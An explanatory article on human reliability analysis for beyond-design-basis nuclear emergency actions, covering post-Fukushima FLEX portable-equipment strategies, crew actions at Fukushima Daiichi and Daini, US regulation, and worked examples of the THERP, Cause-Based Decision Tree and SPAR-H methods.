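# Human reliability analysis for beyond-design-basis and post-Fukushima emergency actions

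## What does human reliability analysis estimate, and what is a beyond-design-basis action?

Human reliability analysis (HRA) estimates how likely people are to fail at a task on which safety depends. It is used mainly in the nuclear industry as part of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which models the frequency of an accident from the probabilities of equipment failures, such as a pump failing to start, and human failures, such as an operator failing to start it. Since the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi, when crews tried to cool reactors that had lost nearly all electrical power, analysts have also needed probabilities for work far from the control room, such as towing a portable generator across a damaged site and connecting it before the batteries run down.

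### How a human failure enters a risk model

Suppose that a plant loses its offsite power and its emergency diesel generators together once in 50,000 years on average, a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year. (This figure and the others in the example are invented.) Engineers call the condition a station blackout. Batteries keep the instruments and some valves working for a few hours, and the crew can prevent damage to the reactor core by connecting a portable generator within that time. If crews fail at this once in ten attempts, the frequency of core damage by this route is

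2 × 10⁻⁵ per year × 0.1 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year,

or once in 500,000 years. The generator itself may also break down. If that happens one time in twenty, the chance that no power arrives is 1 − (0.9 × 0.95) = 0.145, and the frequency rises to 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ per year.

A human failure event is the failure of a defined human action, such as a crew connecting a generator before the batteries run out. The analyst includes it in the model as a basic event, alongside equipment failures such as broken pumps and stuck valves. Its probability is the human error probability (HEP). According to *Human Reliability Analysis*, a training lecture from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), analysts use the term "failure event" partly to avoid implying blame. In the model, a crew that has too little time to finish the job has failed, even if nobody made a mistake. The failure can be an omission or a wrong act,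 such as closing a valve that should have stayed open. Analysts usually define the event as the failure of a whole crew task and cover individual switch operations in the supporting analysis.

Whether a crew failed can depend on how the analyst defines the event. The same NRC lecture includes an example from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which lost its feedwater in 1985 after an operator's error. Feedwater carries heat away from the reactor by way of the steam generators. The procedures called for feed and bleed, an emergency cooling method that would have been very expensive for the owner. The shift supervisor decided to wait for the auxiliary feedwater instead, and his staff restored it. He failed if the event is defined as "crew fails to start feed and bleed", but succeeded if it is defined as "crew fails to restore cooling".

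### Why the probability is always conditional

There is no such thing as the probability that operators fail to connect a generator. In the NRC's notation the error probability is a function of three things:

HEP = P(human failure event) = f(task, scenario context, performance-influencing factors)

The task is the defined action. The scenario context is what has happened at the plant up to that point. Performance-influencing factors are conditions that raise or lower the chance of error, such as training, stress, darkness, procedure quality and equipment layout. The same people using the same generator will have a different error probability on a dry afternoon than at night after a flood, with debris on the road and half the shift missing.

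*Applying HRA to FLEX* (Xing, Kichline and colleagues, 2020) reports an NRC project in which six experts estimated error probabilities for work with portable equipment. The estimates were very sensitive to small changes in the scenario or in how the action was specified, so the project team limited them to the actions and scenarios that the panel had defined. An estimate is meaningless if it is taken out of its scenario and applied to another plant.

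Analysts mostly assume that the factors multiply. With a base error probability of 0.01, a doubling for darkness and a fivefold increase for poor training then give a probability of 0.1. If the two effects add instead, darkness contributes 0.01 and poor training 0.04, for a total of 0.06. According to the NRC lecture, some data might support addition. The difference is tolerable with two factors, but it grows with each additional one, and a badly damaged plant has many at once.

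An error probability also involves two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance, since some crews would succeed and others would fail even with everything in the description fixed. The second is the analyst's uncertainty about the right value, which is expressed as a range or distribution around it. Human reliability analysis assumes, as the NRC states, that human actions are predictable in a probabilistic sense, given specific tasks (often with specific procedures and training) and staff who are trying to do the right thing. It therefore excludes sabotage. The assumption is less well supported for actions with limited procedures and little training.

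### Time and dependency

Comparing the time available with the time required matters a great deal once the work moves outdoors. The time available runs from the first sign that the action is necessary to the moment when it can no longer help, and plant physics largely determines it. The time required is how long the crew needs to notice, decide, travel and do the work. If the time required exceeds the time available, the action is not feasible and its error probability is 1, whatever the crew's skill. Usually both times are uncertain, and part of the error probability is the chance that the job takes longer than the time available.

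The other idea is dependency, the rise in the probability of one human failure when an earlier one has occurred. Suppose the crew in the example can save the core with either the portable generator or a portable pump, and has a 0.1 probability of failing with each. If the two failures are independent, the probability of both is 0.01. But if the crew failed with the generator because the only towing vehicle was stuck, or because the people who knew the equipment could not reach the site, the same problem could stop it from using the pump. If the crew also fails with the pump in half the cases where it fails with the generator, the probability of both failures is 0.05, five times higher. A model that ignores dependency will therefore greatly underestimate the risk at a plant with several backups.

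### Beyond the design basis

Reactor designers must show that the plant can withstand a set of accidents, called design-basis events, using conservative assumptions and equipment built to special quality standards. For a break in a coolant pipe, for example, they must show by analysis that the emergency cooling system can cope. A beyond-design-basis event is more severe than, or different from, anything in that set. Examples are station blackout and a transient in which the reactor fails to shut down on demand. The NRC made rules for both when operating experience drew attention to the risk, but it did not require the full treatment that a design-basis event gets. A beyond-design-basis action is one that people must carry out in a beyond-design-basis event, often with equipment and instructions that the original design did not include.

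Regulation sets the boundary between design-basis and beyond-design-basis events, and in the United States that boundary has been loosely defined. The NRC's general definitions for reactors include neither "design basis event" nor "beyond design basis event", as the agency acknowledges in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule announced on 1 July 2026. The rule would add both definitions, and draft guidance would sort events into the two classes mainly by how often the initiating event occurs. The definitions would be mandatory for new applicants and optional for existing plants. The treatment of station blackout would not change. However, some events that no regulation names could be dropped from consideration as not credible, presumably along with the human actions that would deal with them.

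Crews have different written guidance for different stages of an accident, and the differences weigh heavily on an error probability.

| Guidance | When crews use it | Character |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency operating procedures | Before core damage, from the control room | Detailed steps, which crews train on often |
| FLEX support guidelines | When crews deploy portable equipment, usually after an extended loss of power | Less detailed, with much of the work outside the control room |
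| Severe accident management guidelines | After core damage | Options to weigh, with advice or decisions from the technical support center |

The technical support center is the on-site emergency team that advises the control room and takes over some decisions in a long accident. An analyst studying the first kind of guidance can ask whether the crew will miss a step, but the last kind may not have a single correct step. Handing over from one set of guidance to another is a separate task that people can also fail. In 2015 the NRC proposed requiring an "integrated response capability" that would have tied sets of guidelines together. The rule now in force does not include this requirement or mention severe accident management guidelines.

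### What the regulator ordered, and what FLEX is

After Fukushima the NRC ordered all US nuclear plants to prepare strategies for coping without their permanent sources of electrical power for an indefinite time. The main order, EA-12-049, dates from 2012. The industry's answer was FLEX, short for diverse and flexible coping strategies, which relies largely on portable pumps and generators. EPRI's *Incorporating Flexible Mitigation Strategies into PRA Models* (2014), a study by the US power industry's research institute, sets out its three phases:

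1. The crew copes at first with the equipment already installed in the plant, which in a blackout means batteries and pumps that need no AC power.
2. The crew moves over to portable equipment stored on the site.
3. Further equipment arrives from off the site and supports the plant until permanent systems are working again.

Most of the difficulty for human reliability analysis comes from the second phase, when a few people have to move, connect and run heavy equipment in limited time.

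Two actions in and near the control room determine the time available. When the crew concludes that AC power will not come back in time, it declares an extended loss of AC power (ELAP), which starts the FLEX strategies. Operators then perform a deep load shed, switching off non-essential electrical loads so that the batteries last longer. The crew may have to decide whether to declare an ELAP while other staff are still reporting that a diesel generator is nearly fixed. The declaration also commits scarce staff and leads to the shutdown of equipment that the crew might have wanted to keep running.

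A late declaration reduces the time available for later actions, as another example with invented figures shows. Suppose the batteries last four hours at full load and deep load shed halves the drain. If the crew declares an ELAP after one hour and sheds load at once, the remaining three hours of charge stretch to six. If it does so after two hours, the remaining two hours stretch to four. Work on the portable generator starts at the declaration and takes five hours, so the generator is ready an hour before the batteries run out in the first case and an hour after in the second, although the field team performs identically in both. One hour of delay in the control room removes two hours from the time available outside, so an analyst cannot estimate the probabilities of the control-room and field failures separately and multiply them.

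The legal basis has since moved from the order to a regulation. The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) added section 50.155 to Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which made the requirements general, and the agency withdrew order EA-12-049 on 9 September 2022. The online federal code still carried the 2019 wording on 10 July 2026 (eCFR, *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*). Each plant must have strategies that assume the loss of all AC power together with normal access to the body of water or other sink that removes its heat. The strategies must maintain or restore cooling of the core and spent fuel pool, preserve the containment, and provide for off-site help. A companion paragraph covers fires and explosions that destroy large areas of the plant.

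Some details in the eCFR text directly affect error probabilities. The training requirement is one sentence long and sets neither an interval nor a minimum amount of hands-on practice. The equipment needs reasonable protection against natural hazards of the magnitude assumed for the plant's design basis, so an analyst studying a larger flood or earthquake cannot assume that the generator is still usable. Plants may also change how they meet the section without prior NRC approval if they show continued compliance and keep records. Compliant plants can still give their crews quite different tasks.

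It is less certain that the 2019 wording will last. Under Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, the NRC is revising its regulations wholesale, with final rules due by late November 2026 (NRC, *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*). The summary of major provisions in the July proposal does not include section 50.155. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) describes a further overhaul that would apply to existing plants as well as new applicants. The first major reactor rule to become final under the order, at the end of October, concerned the use of test data from government reactor programmes (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*), so the new event definitions were still only a proposal.

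### Two uses of the same equipment, and why plants want credit

The plants bought this equipment for extreme external events, such as an earthquake or flood that disables both offsite power and the diesel generators. But a portable generator is just as useful when one diesel is out of service for maintenance, a grid fault cuts offsite power, and the second diesel then fails. Xing and colleagues treat these as two separate kinds of scenario, and an analyst has to do the same. In the second kind, clear roads and a full staff should help, but the crew may want the generator before it has any reason to declare an ELAP. It would then have to decide whether to use the generator in a situation the strategy wasn't written for.

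EPRI noted in 2014 that plants often had no obligation to include FLEX in their risk models, but that many saw an advantage in doing so. The advantage is "credit", a reduction in the calculated frequency of core damage, as the example from the beginning shows. If the analyst treats connecting the generator as not feasible, the error probability is 1 and the frequency stays at 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year, as if the plant had no generator. Leaving breakdowns aside, an error probability of 0.5 halves the frequency, and 0.1 cuts it to a tenth.

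Credit matters because plants use risk estimates to argue for licence changes, such as a longer permitted repair time for a diesel generator. The NRC keeps its own risk model for every operating reactor. Xing and colleagues explain that NRC staff use these models to check such requests, consider requests for temporary relief from enforcement, evaluate events, and grade the seriousness of inspection findings. If the plant claims a failure probability of 0.1 for an action and the regulator's method allows only 1, the two sides will disagree about the risk. Because the plant benefits from a low estimate, the basis for that estimate deserves close scrutiny.

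Plants can already make some changes without asking the NRC first, as long as the changes cause no "more than minimal increase" in the frequency of accidents or the likelihood of equipment malfunctions. The July 2026 proposal would let plants demonstrate this with quantitative results from their risk models, so error probabilities for portable equipment would feed into decisions that the NRC does not review in advance. The experts on the NRC's panel doubted that a lower core damage frequency was the only measure of FLEX's value. They thought the extra equipment strengthens a plant's layers of defence whether or not it changes the calculated frequency.

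## What did the crews at Fukushima have to do?

The earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011, and for the next 40 minutes the work at Fukushima Daiichi was fairly routine. Three of the six reactors were running, and all three shut down automatically. The shaking cut the offsite power, the emergency diesel generators started, and the crews followed procedures they knew. The first tsunami arrived at 15:27. By 15:41 Units 1 to 5 had no AC power. Units 1 and 2 had also lost battery power, and the lights, gauges and controls in their shared control room gradually failed. Unit 3 kept some battery power for a time, and one diesel generator at Unit 6 survived because it was air-cooled and stood above the flood.

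Two American accounts reconstruct what people did at Fukushima. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) is a report from the US National Academies, not the nuclear regulator (the NRC), and relies heavily on the Japanese government's Investigation Committee. INPO's *Special Report on the Nuclear Accident* (2011) is a chronology by the US nuclear operators' institute. Both depend on records and testimony from TEPCO, the plant's owner, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent accounts would be.

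The control room operators reported to an on-site emergency response centre under the site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, and the centre dealt with TEPCO's headquarters in Tokyo. Operators read the emergency procedures by flashlight and found little they could apply. According to the Investigation Committee, as quoted by the National Research Council, the procedures made no reference to a loss of all AC and DC power and assumed working instruments and controls. The table breaks the main tasks into the parts an HRA analyst would examine.

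| Task | Detect and understand | Decide | Carry out | Coordinate | Procedure or training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore instruments | Which gauges were dead, and whether revived ones read correctly | Which readings to restore first | Wire batteries into panels in the dark | Find batteries, telephone readings to the response centre | None for a total loss of power |
| Keep Unit 1's isolation condenser cooling | Whether cooling had stopped | Whether to reopen valves or find other water | Work the valves when power flickered back | Report each valve change | For normal use only |
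| Vent the containment | How high the pressure was | When to release radioactive gas | Open valves by hand, later with compressed air | Government, evacuation, field teams | Yes, but only with power |
| Inject water by fire engine | Whether reactor pressure was low enough | Which reactor to serve, with which water | Clear a route, lay hoses, keep the engine fuelled | Operators, firefighters, response centre | Not in the accident procedures |
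| Lay temporary power to Unit 2 | Which pumps and switchgear had stayed dry | Which pump to power | Drag heavy cable through debris | Outside suppliers, electricians, labourers | Plans covered power from a neighbouring unit |
| Lay temporary power at Units 5 and 6 and at Fukushima Daini | Which power sources had survived | What to connect first | Lay and connect cable | Help between units | Largely yes, with some improvisation |

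### Instruments and the isolation condenser

Workers carried batteries and cables into the control room for Units 1 and 2, checked the wiring against drawings, and connected the batteries directly to the instrument panels. At 21:19 they got a reading for Unit 1 that put the water 200 mm above the top of the fuel. The wiring had worked, but the reading was probably wrong. The gauge compares the water in the reactor with a column of water in a reference pipe, and if heat boils that column away, the gauge reads too high. INPO reports that TEPCO thought this may have happened in all three damaged reactors. An analyst who looked only at the wiring would record a success, although the reading helped persuade the response centre that Unit 1 still had cooling.

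The American Nuclear Society's timeline, *Fukushima Appendix H*, reports that crews used car batteries to read Unit 1's reactor pressure at 02:45 on 12 March. Supplies were a constant problem. At Unit 3, collecting batteries from employees' cars took almost two hours, and connecting them took another hour. For Unit 2, crews received 2-volt batteries when they needed 12-volt ones.

The isolation condenser was Unit 1's main means of cooling without AC power. Steam from the reactor passes through a tank of water, condenses, and flows back without a pump. Before the tsunami, operators had been opening and closing one valve so that the reactor would not cool faster than the procedures allowed. They closed it at about 15:34, minutes before the power failed. When the circuit that detects broken pipes lost its own DC supply, it sent a signal to close all four condenser valves, as it would for a break.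 Nobody in the control room expected this. Two of the valves are inside the containment, where nobody can reach them, and they need AC power to reopen. The evidence in 2014 suggested that these two had closed most of the way.

At first the operators assumed the condenser was working. When some DC power returned at around 18:00, they saw that two of the outer valves were shut. They opened the valves at 18:18, heard and saw steam, and told the response centre that the condenser was running. At 18:25 they closed one valve again, for reasons neither account establishes, and did not tell the centre. By about 18:30 they were convinced the condenser had failed. The centre did not fully understand this until about 23:50.

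In simulations cited by the National Research Council, the water fell to the top of the fuel two and a half to three hours after the earthquake, between about 17:15 and 17:45. The core was therefore probably already becoming exposed when the operators got their first valve indication, and better communication at 18:25 might not have saved it. Better communication could still have sped up other work. The operators asked the centre for batteries to open the reactor's relief valves, but the person who took the request did not grasp its urgency, and the centre did not act on it for several hours.

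Meanwhile the centre was more worried about Unit 2. A steam-driven pump there was running, and continued to run for almost three days, but operators had no indication of this, so workers went to look. INPO says this check normally takes about ten minutes. It took the workers more than an hour in the dark, with water nearly over their boots, and they got only close enough to hear faint metallic sounds.

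### Venting by hand

Steam from Unit 1's reactor was meanwhile raising the pressure in the containment. The first pressure reading, at 23:50, was already above the design limit. To lower the pressure, the crew had to release gas through a vent line, but the venting procedure relied on powered valves. From around midnight, operators used drawings to work out which valves they could turn by hand, where they were, and how to reach them.

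The decision to vent involved people far from the plant. TEPCO's headquarters told the station to vent after a government press conference planned for 03:00, and the station then waited for confirmation that residents had left. The procedures required managers only to know the state of the evacuation, but TEPCO staff had come to read them as requiring managers to wait for it to finish. The first team left the control room shortly after 09:00.

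Each team had two people, and because field teams could not communicate with the control room, each had to return before the next could leave. In the room with the second valve, workers could stay only 17 minutes without exceeding the emergency dose limit of 100 millisieverts. The first team opened its valve, and each member received about 25 millisieverts. The second team turned back, and one member received 106 millisieverts. The National Research Council reports that the third team turned back, but INPO reports that it never left.

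Operators then tried the second valve three times from the control room, using batteries and whatever air pressure remained in the lines. It may have opened briefly. Workers finally opened a larger valve with a small compressor brought from a subcontractor's office. Venting began at about 14:30 on 12 March.

Operators did manage to work some valves in the reactor buildings by hand. On the evening of 11 March, they lined up the valves through which fire engines would later inject water into Units 1 and 2. They struggled with locked doors, missing keys and stiff valve wheels, but finished before contamination ruled out long stays in the buildings. Radiation had restricted access to Unit 1's reactor building by 21:51, two hours before the venting team learned from a containment pressure reading that it needed to go in.

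### Water from a fire engine

Yoshida ordered preparations to inject water with fire engines at about 17:10 on the first day. The plant had three engines, bought after an earthquake in 2007 affected another TEPCO plant. The tsunami wrecked one and road damage cut off another. A displaced oil tank blocked one road to Unit 1 and a security gate without power blocked the other, so the third engine could not reach the unit until workers broke the lock on a gate.

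The procedures included injection with the plant's diesel-driven fire pump, but not with fire engines. The diesel pump had been idling in readiness, but it stopped at 01:48 on 12 March and would not restart after workers refuelled it and replaced its batteries. None of the response centre's 12 functional teams was clearly responsible for injection with fire engines. The National Research Council found that practical preparations did not begin until dawn that day, and that neither the shift team nor the firefighters understood that connecting the engine was their responsibility.

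Fresh water began to flow at 05:46. For the first few hours the rate averaged less than 38 litres a minute, because the pressure in the reactor was nearly as high as the fire engine's pumping pressure. Reactor and containment pressure had equalised, so the reactor pressure could not fall further until someone vented the containment. After venting, the average rose to about 190 litres a minute. For an HRA analyst, this is a dependency with a physical cause, because the injection team could do everything right and still deliver too little water if the venting team had not finished.

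At Unit 2 on 14 March, reactor pressure had fallen far enough by 19:03 for a fire engine to inject water. At 19:20 a worker on a periodic tour found that the engine had run out of fuel, and water did not flow until 19:54. Nobody could stay beside the engine to monitor its fuel, because debris from two explosions had made the area too radioactive.

### Cables and hoses that an explosion destroyed

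Portable generators began to arrive late on 11 March, delayed by damaged roads and traffic. The station's electrical system was too badly flooded to take their power, so workers tested equipment until they found pumps at Unit 2 that had stayed dry. To connect one generator, 40 people dragged cable through debris and floodwater, around manholes whose covers the tsunami had blown off. The cable was 10 cm thick and 200 m long, and weighed more than a ton. Aftershocks and tsunami warnings kept interrupting them.

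They finished at 15:30 on 12 March. At 15:36 hydrogen from Unit 1's damaged core exploded. Debris injured five workers and damaged the cable, the generator and the hoses laid out to inject seawater into Units 1 and 2. Field work stopped while everyone evacuated to the response centre. An explosion at Unit 3 disrupted work again on 14 March. It destroyed the fire engine and hoses then in use, and damaged a temporary power supply that was holding open a vent valve at Unit 2.

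A failure to cool a different reactor caused this, not a failure by the cable crew or an ordinary equipment breakdown. A risk model that treats each reactor separately cannot represent that cause well.

### What was different at Units 5 and 6 and at Fukushima Daini

The same tsunami hit Fukushima Daini, TEPCO's other plant on that coast. Crews there also laid temporary power cables, and none of the reactors suffered core damage. The National Research Council calls the response a "huge success story" for procedures and training, but notes that some of Daini's power sources had survived. Crews could share power between units and help one another restore cooling in time.

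Units 5 and 6 at Daiichi allow a closer comparison. Unit 5 had lost all AC power, but Unit 6 had a surviving diesel and the plant had a cable ready to link the two. Power reached Unit 5 at around 05:00 on 12 March. Four members of the recovery team laid about 70 m of cable to connect more equipment. That cable was in a contractor's warehouse because the units were undergoing inspection. Operators could still read Unit 5's water level on a gauge with its own power supply. They also had more time, because the reactor had been shut down since January and its fuel produced little heat.

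TEPCO credited training, experience and close cooperation for the safe outcome. The National Research Council thought TEPCO understated the role of improvisation and luck. For instance, workers had to pry open a nitrogen line to lower Unit 5's pressure. The crews may well have differed in skill, but comparing them cannot show this, because those who succeeded also had more electrical power, better information and more time.

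### Errors, and tasks nobody could have done

The clearest possible error was at Unit 3, where the operators had shed battery loads early and kept the reactor cooled for a day and a half. At about 02:45 on 13 March, they shut down the high-pressure injection pump before they had a working way to lower the reactor's pressure. They feared the pump would fail and planned to switch to the diesel-driven fire pump. The relief valves did not open and the injection pump would not restart. Their colleagues in the response centre had agreed to the plan without telling Yoshida, who learned of the situation at 03:55. Water did not reach the reactor until 09:25.

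The shutdown was a poor decision. HRA classes it as an error of commission, a deliberate act that makes matters worse, because it disabled a safety system that was still running. The National Research Council also doubts that the plan would have worked even if the relief valves had opened, because the fire pump was probably too weak for the rapidly rising pressure.

The second venting team's case is different because no crew could have opened that valve by hand at 09:30 within the dose limit. The error probability was therefore 1, and the failure is not evidence of how often people make mistakes. Counting it as a human error would make crews look less reliable than they are, and would suggest more training when the crew needed a valve that someone could open from a safe place.

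The accident provides too little data to derive a failure rate. One core-damage accident in one event of this kind is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with any underlying probability from 0.025 to 1. Treating the three damaged reactors as three independent trials would raise the lower limit to 0.29, but they were not independent, because they shared roads, fire engines, a response centre and the effects of each other's explosions.

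Counting individual actions doesn't help either. Venting Unit 1 could count as one late success, or as four failed attempts at one valve followed by success with another. Nobody has a full list of the actions that went smoothly, because investigators concentrated on what went wrong. The conditions were also specific to that afternoon. TEPCO told the National Research Council that the response could have been worse at night or on a weekend, when fewer people are on site.

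### What the reviews asked of human reliability analysis

Appendix J of the National Research Council's report describes what HRA would need to represent such an accident. An analysis confined to the control room would miss the response centre, headquarters and government, all of which influenced the operators' actions. It would also miss the cumulative strain. The first shift at Daiichi stayed through the next three, and people worked in fear for their own lives without news of their families. The appendix also includes injuries, because caring for a hurt colleague takes staff away from the emergency.

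*PSA Technology Reminders and Challenges Revealed by the Great East Japan Earthquake* (Siu, Compton and colleagues, 2016), a review by NRC staff, lists ten issues for HRA. Three are "reminders", which existing techniques can probably handle if analysts use them properly: whether recovery actions are feasible and how long they are delayed, how missing information affects decisions, and how much crews differ. The other seven are "challenges" that available methods could not yet treat routinely. They include the deliberate disabling of safety systems, conflicting orders from several decision makers, fatigue and radiation dose that build up over days, and the loss of most of a site's staff, as at Daiichi on 15 March, when about 650 people left temporarily and about 70 remained.

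One of their judgments, like the Davis-Besse case, depends on how success is defined. They count the delay of venting until residents had left as an example of good teamwork. INPO lists the same delay among the reasons water reached Unit 1 so late. Both are right, because the delay protected the people nearby and harmed the reactor. Siu and colleagues point out that after core damage there may be no available outcome that deserves to be called a success. This difficulty also concerns the French analysts who have compared their HORAAM method with Fukushima.

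Both reviews also object to discarding scenarios too early. Risk analysts normally screen out very unlikely events to keep the model manageable, and Appendix J warns that this would probably have removed an accident like Fukushima before anyone examined the human actions in it. Siu and colleagues criticise a related shortcut, "game over" modelling, which assumes that any flood above a certain height destroys the core and so gives no credit for anything people do afterwards. At Daiichi, most of the installed equipment for limiting the accident was useless without power, and recovery depended on plans that staff improvised. Appendix J therefore argues that HRA should represent people as a source of recovery as well as of failure.

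The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Post-Fukushima Action Implementation at Nuclear Installations* (2023) examines what plants changed after the accident, using responses from regulators in seven countries and 40 reports of lessons from nuclear operators. Nearly all the significant improvements depend on human action, often under conditions known to narrow attention, reduce working memory and disrupt communication within a crew. The 40 reports are useful as examples, but the agency warns against treating them as representative because the operators chose which lessons to submit. At a Czech plant, analysts used times measured in a drill to study how staff would connect mobile generators to four reactors within ten hours. They found that the plan relied on a single inspection electrician for the whole plant, and that moving a heavy cable spool to the second floor might take more people than expected.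 Such findings can improve a plan before anyone estimates how likely it is to succeed. The agency acknowledges that these actions are hard to test under realistic conditions.

Siu and colleagues thought that experts could use newer HRA methods to represent most of what happened at Fukushima, at least in broad terms. In 2016, analysts lacked guidance on how to do this and a technical basis for that guidance.

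## Why did existing methods not fit these actions?

Many HRA methods existed before Fukushima, but most suited a control-room crew with working instruments, detailed procedures and regular practice. Boring, St Germain and colleagues, from Idaho National Laboratory and the Canadian nuclear regulator, point out that the developers of most current methods had design-basis accidents in mind. THERP, the Cause-Based Decision Tree and SPAR-H, three methods commonly used in the United States, estimate probabilities in different ways, so each has different problems when applied to outdoor actions.

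The NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (2006) reviewed all three. Critics had complained that practitioners treated human performance inconsistently, and that methods gave different results because they used different assumptions. The review advised analysts to match the method to the application. The review was written for plants running at full power, and its foreword warns that the evaluations may not be entirely sufficient for external events.

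### THERP and jobs made of many steps

THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, dates from the early 1980s. The analyst breaks an action into steps and uses tables in a handbook to find the probability of omitting each step or doing it wrongly, for instance by choosing the wrong circuit breaker from a row of similar ones. The analyst then adjusts these probabilities for stress and experience, allows for dependency between steps and for the chance that someone notices and corrects an error, and combines the results. The method works only if the action can be divided into steps that the tables cover.

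In its 2014 gap assessment, EPRI split the work in four plants' FLEX plans into subtasks and compared each subtask with THERP's tables. It also reviewed procedures for 17 tasks.

| Subtask | What THERP offers |
|---|---|
| Select and switch a circuit breaker | Error rates that apply wherever the breaker is |
| Connect a generator's power cable | A rate for badly joined connectors, perhaps not meant for this type of cable |
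| Turn a valve by hand | Rates for installed valves, which could reasonably apply to valves on hoses |
| Start a pump or generator | Rates for ordinary controls, but none for touch screens or pull starts |
| Load, tow and unload equipment | No data |
| Connect a hose or remove a flange | No data |
| Clear debris from the route | No data, and the time needed varies from event to event |
| Hold a water level steady | Rates for single valve movements and gauge readings, but not for continuous control |

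Existing methods fit the electrical work fairly well but hardly fit the hauling and plumbing. Some gaps may not matter much. EPRI was unsure whether clearing debris needs a separate error probability, since it may be enough to add the clearing time to the travel time. Some analysts assumed that the equipment's failure rate already includes damage during transport, but the industry had no standard approach. Not all the gaps are unique to FLEX. Analysts generally overlook the difficulty of continuous control in ordinary risk models too, although portable equipment can make such control harder. In one design, a single throttle valve limited the flow to one steam generator and diverted the rest to another, so each adjustment affected both.

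THERP also struggles with long jobs, even when the tables cover every step. Aligning a portable pump at one plant took 30 to 40 steps. Suppose, with invented figures, that a job has 35 steps and that crews get each one wrong three times in a thousand. The probability of at least one error is

1 − 0.997³⁵ = 0.10.

If the probability of an error is 0.1 and a colleague catches nine out of ten errors, the probability of an uncaught error is 0.01. An analyst who does not know about the colleague's checks will overestimate this probability tenfold. EPRI gives this as the main reason THERP can produce unrealistically high probabilities for FLEX work.

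In one procedure, the crew connects a pump to a temporary cable, then briefly switches on the power to see whether the pump turns the right way. THERP's rates for checking mostly describe one person inspecting another's work, but here the same person does both. According to EPRI, an analyst might assume that the check fails to catch the error every time, half the time, or once in a thousand times. The final probability could depend heavily on that choice. For the same job, THERP's estimate can therefore be pushed too low because it has no data for towing and too high because the analyst has missed the crew's checks.

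### The Cause-Based Decision Tree and unclear signals

The Cause-Based Decision Tree covers the stage before the hands-on work, when the crew has to notice a problem and decide what to do. It consists of eight small trees, each covering one way the crew could go wrong. Four concern the information, such as a missing indication or a misread gauge, and four concern the procedure, such as a skipped step or a misunderstood instruction. At each fork the analyst answers a question, for example whether the crew has trained on the indication, and every path ends in a probability. The analyst reduces these probabilities where someone could correct the error in time, then adds them up.

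The method therefore needs a recognisable signal and a written instruction linking it to a response, which FLEX does not always provide. One plant's contingency procedure, which leads to the portable pump, starts on conditions such as "Significant Plant Damage". The trees can help an analyst rate the procedure's wording and layout, but they give no probability that the shift supervisor will judge the damage significant in time. A supervisor who still sees another way to restore cooling may have good reason to wait.

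Methods that estimate the chance of a late decision from the time available have a similar problem, because the analyst needs to know when the signal to act appears. If an instruction applies only when staff are free, that moment depends on their other assigned tasks. EPRI also doubts that one such method, based on simulator experiments with control-room crews, suits a decision that may require consulting the technical support center.

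Another plant's FLEX procedure has a clear condition for acting: the crew starts preparing a portable generator if power to essential equipment has not returned within 15 minutes. EPRI found that existing methods handled this decision well. But the instructions for placing the generator specify only "a suitable location on the Turbine Deck", and the procedure does not list the steps for starting its engine. The plant with the vague "Significant Plant Damage" condition has detailed instructions for setting up its pump. An analyst therefore has to examine the decision and the field work separately at each plant.

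### SPAR-H and a worked example

In SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis), the analyst classifies the task as diagnosis, with a base error probability of 0.01, or action, with a base of 0.001, without listing steps or causes. If the task includes both diagnosis and action, the analyst calculates the two probabilities separately and adds them. Eight factors then raise or lower the base probability. Boring and Blackman of Idaho National Laboratory explain that the multipliers typically correspond to nominal, degraded and severely degraded performance, and that some factors also have values for better-than-normal conditions.

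In this example, a crew connects a portable generator outdoors at night after a storm. The multipliers below are the ones the method's manual, NUREG/CR-6883, gives for actions. The ratings are illustrative.

| Factor | Rating | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Nominal | 1 |
| Stress | High | 2 |
| Complexity | Moderate | 2 |
| Experience and training | Low | 3 |
| Procedures | Available, but poor | 5 |
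| Ergonomics | Poor | 10 |
| Fitness for duty | Nominal | 1 |
| Work processes | Nominal | 1 |

The product is 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 × 10 = 600. Multiplying the base by this gives 0.001 × 600 = 0.6. With the base for diagnosis, the same product would give 6, which cannot be a probability. When three or more factors are worse than nominal, the analyst therefore uses a correction:

HEP = (base × product) / (base × (product − 1) + 1)

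= 0.6 / (0.001 × 599 + 1)

= 0.6 / 1.599 = 0.375.

The correction amounts to multiplying the odds of failure instead of the probability. The base odds are 1 to 999, so the new odds are 600 to 999, or 600 failures in 1,599 attempts. The crew is expected to fail about three times in eight. This estimate covers only the connection work, and the decision to use the generator needs its own diagnosis calculation.

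Changing one rating at a time, with everything else as before, gives these results:

| Changed rating | Product | Error probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ergonomics nominal (1) | 60 | 0.057 |
| Procedures nominal (1) | 120 | 0.11 |
| Experience nominal (1) | 200 | 0.17 |
| Stress extreme (5) | 1,500 | 0.60 |
| Procedures incomplete (20) | 2,400 | 0.71 |
| Ergonomics missing or misleading (50) | 3,000 | 0.75 |

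The ergonomics rating alone can change the result from 0.057 to 0.75, a factor of 13. It is also one of the hardest ratings to assign outdoors, because its definition mainly concerns displays, controls and equipment layout. If the generator has a well-designed panel but stands in mud and darkness, one analyst might rate the ergonomics as poor and get 0.375. Another might decide that the high stress rating already covers the mud and darkness, leave ergonomics at nominal, and get 0.057. Both would be following the method, but the first may have counted the same conditions twice, and the second may have given them too little weight.

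Another weakness of SPAR-H is that it uses the same base error rate, 0.001, for any action, whether it is turning a switch or hauling a generator across a site. Most of its multipliers trace back to THERP, which has no data for hauling. Because SPAR-H always produces a number, its analysts are less likely to notice this gap than analysts using THERP, who would find no entry in the tables.

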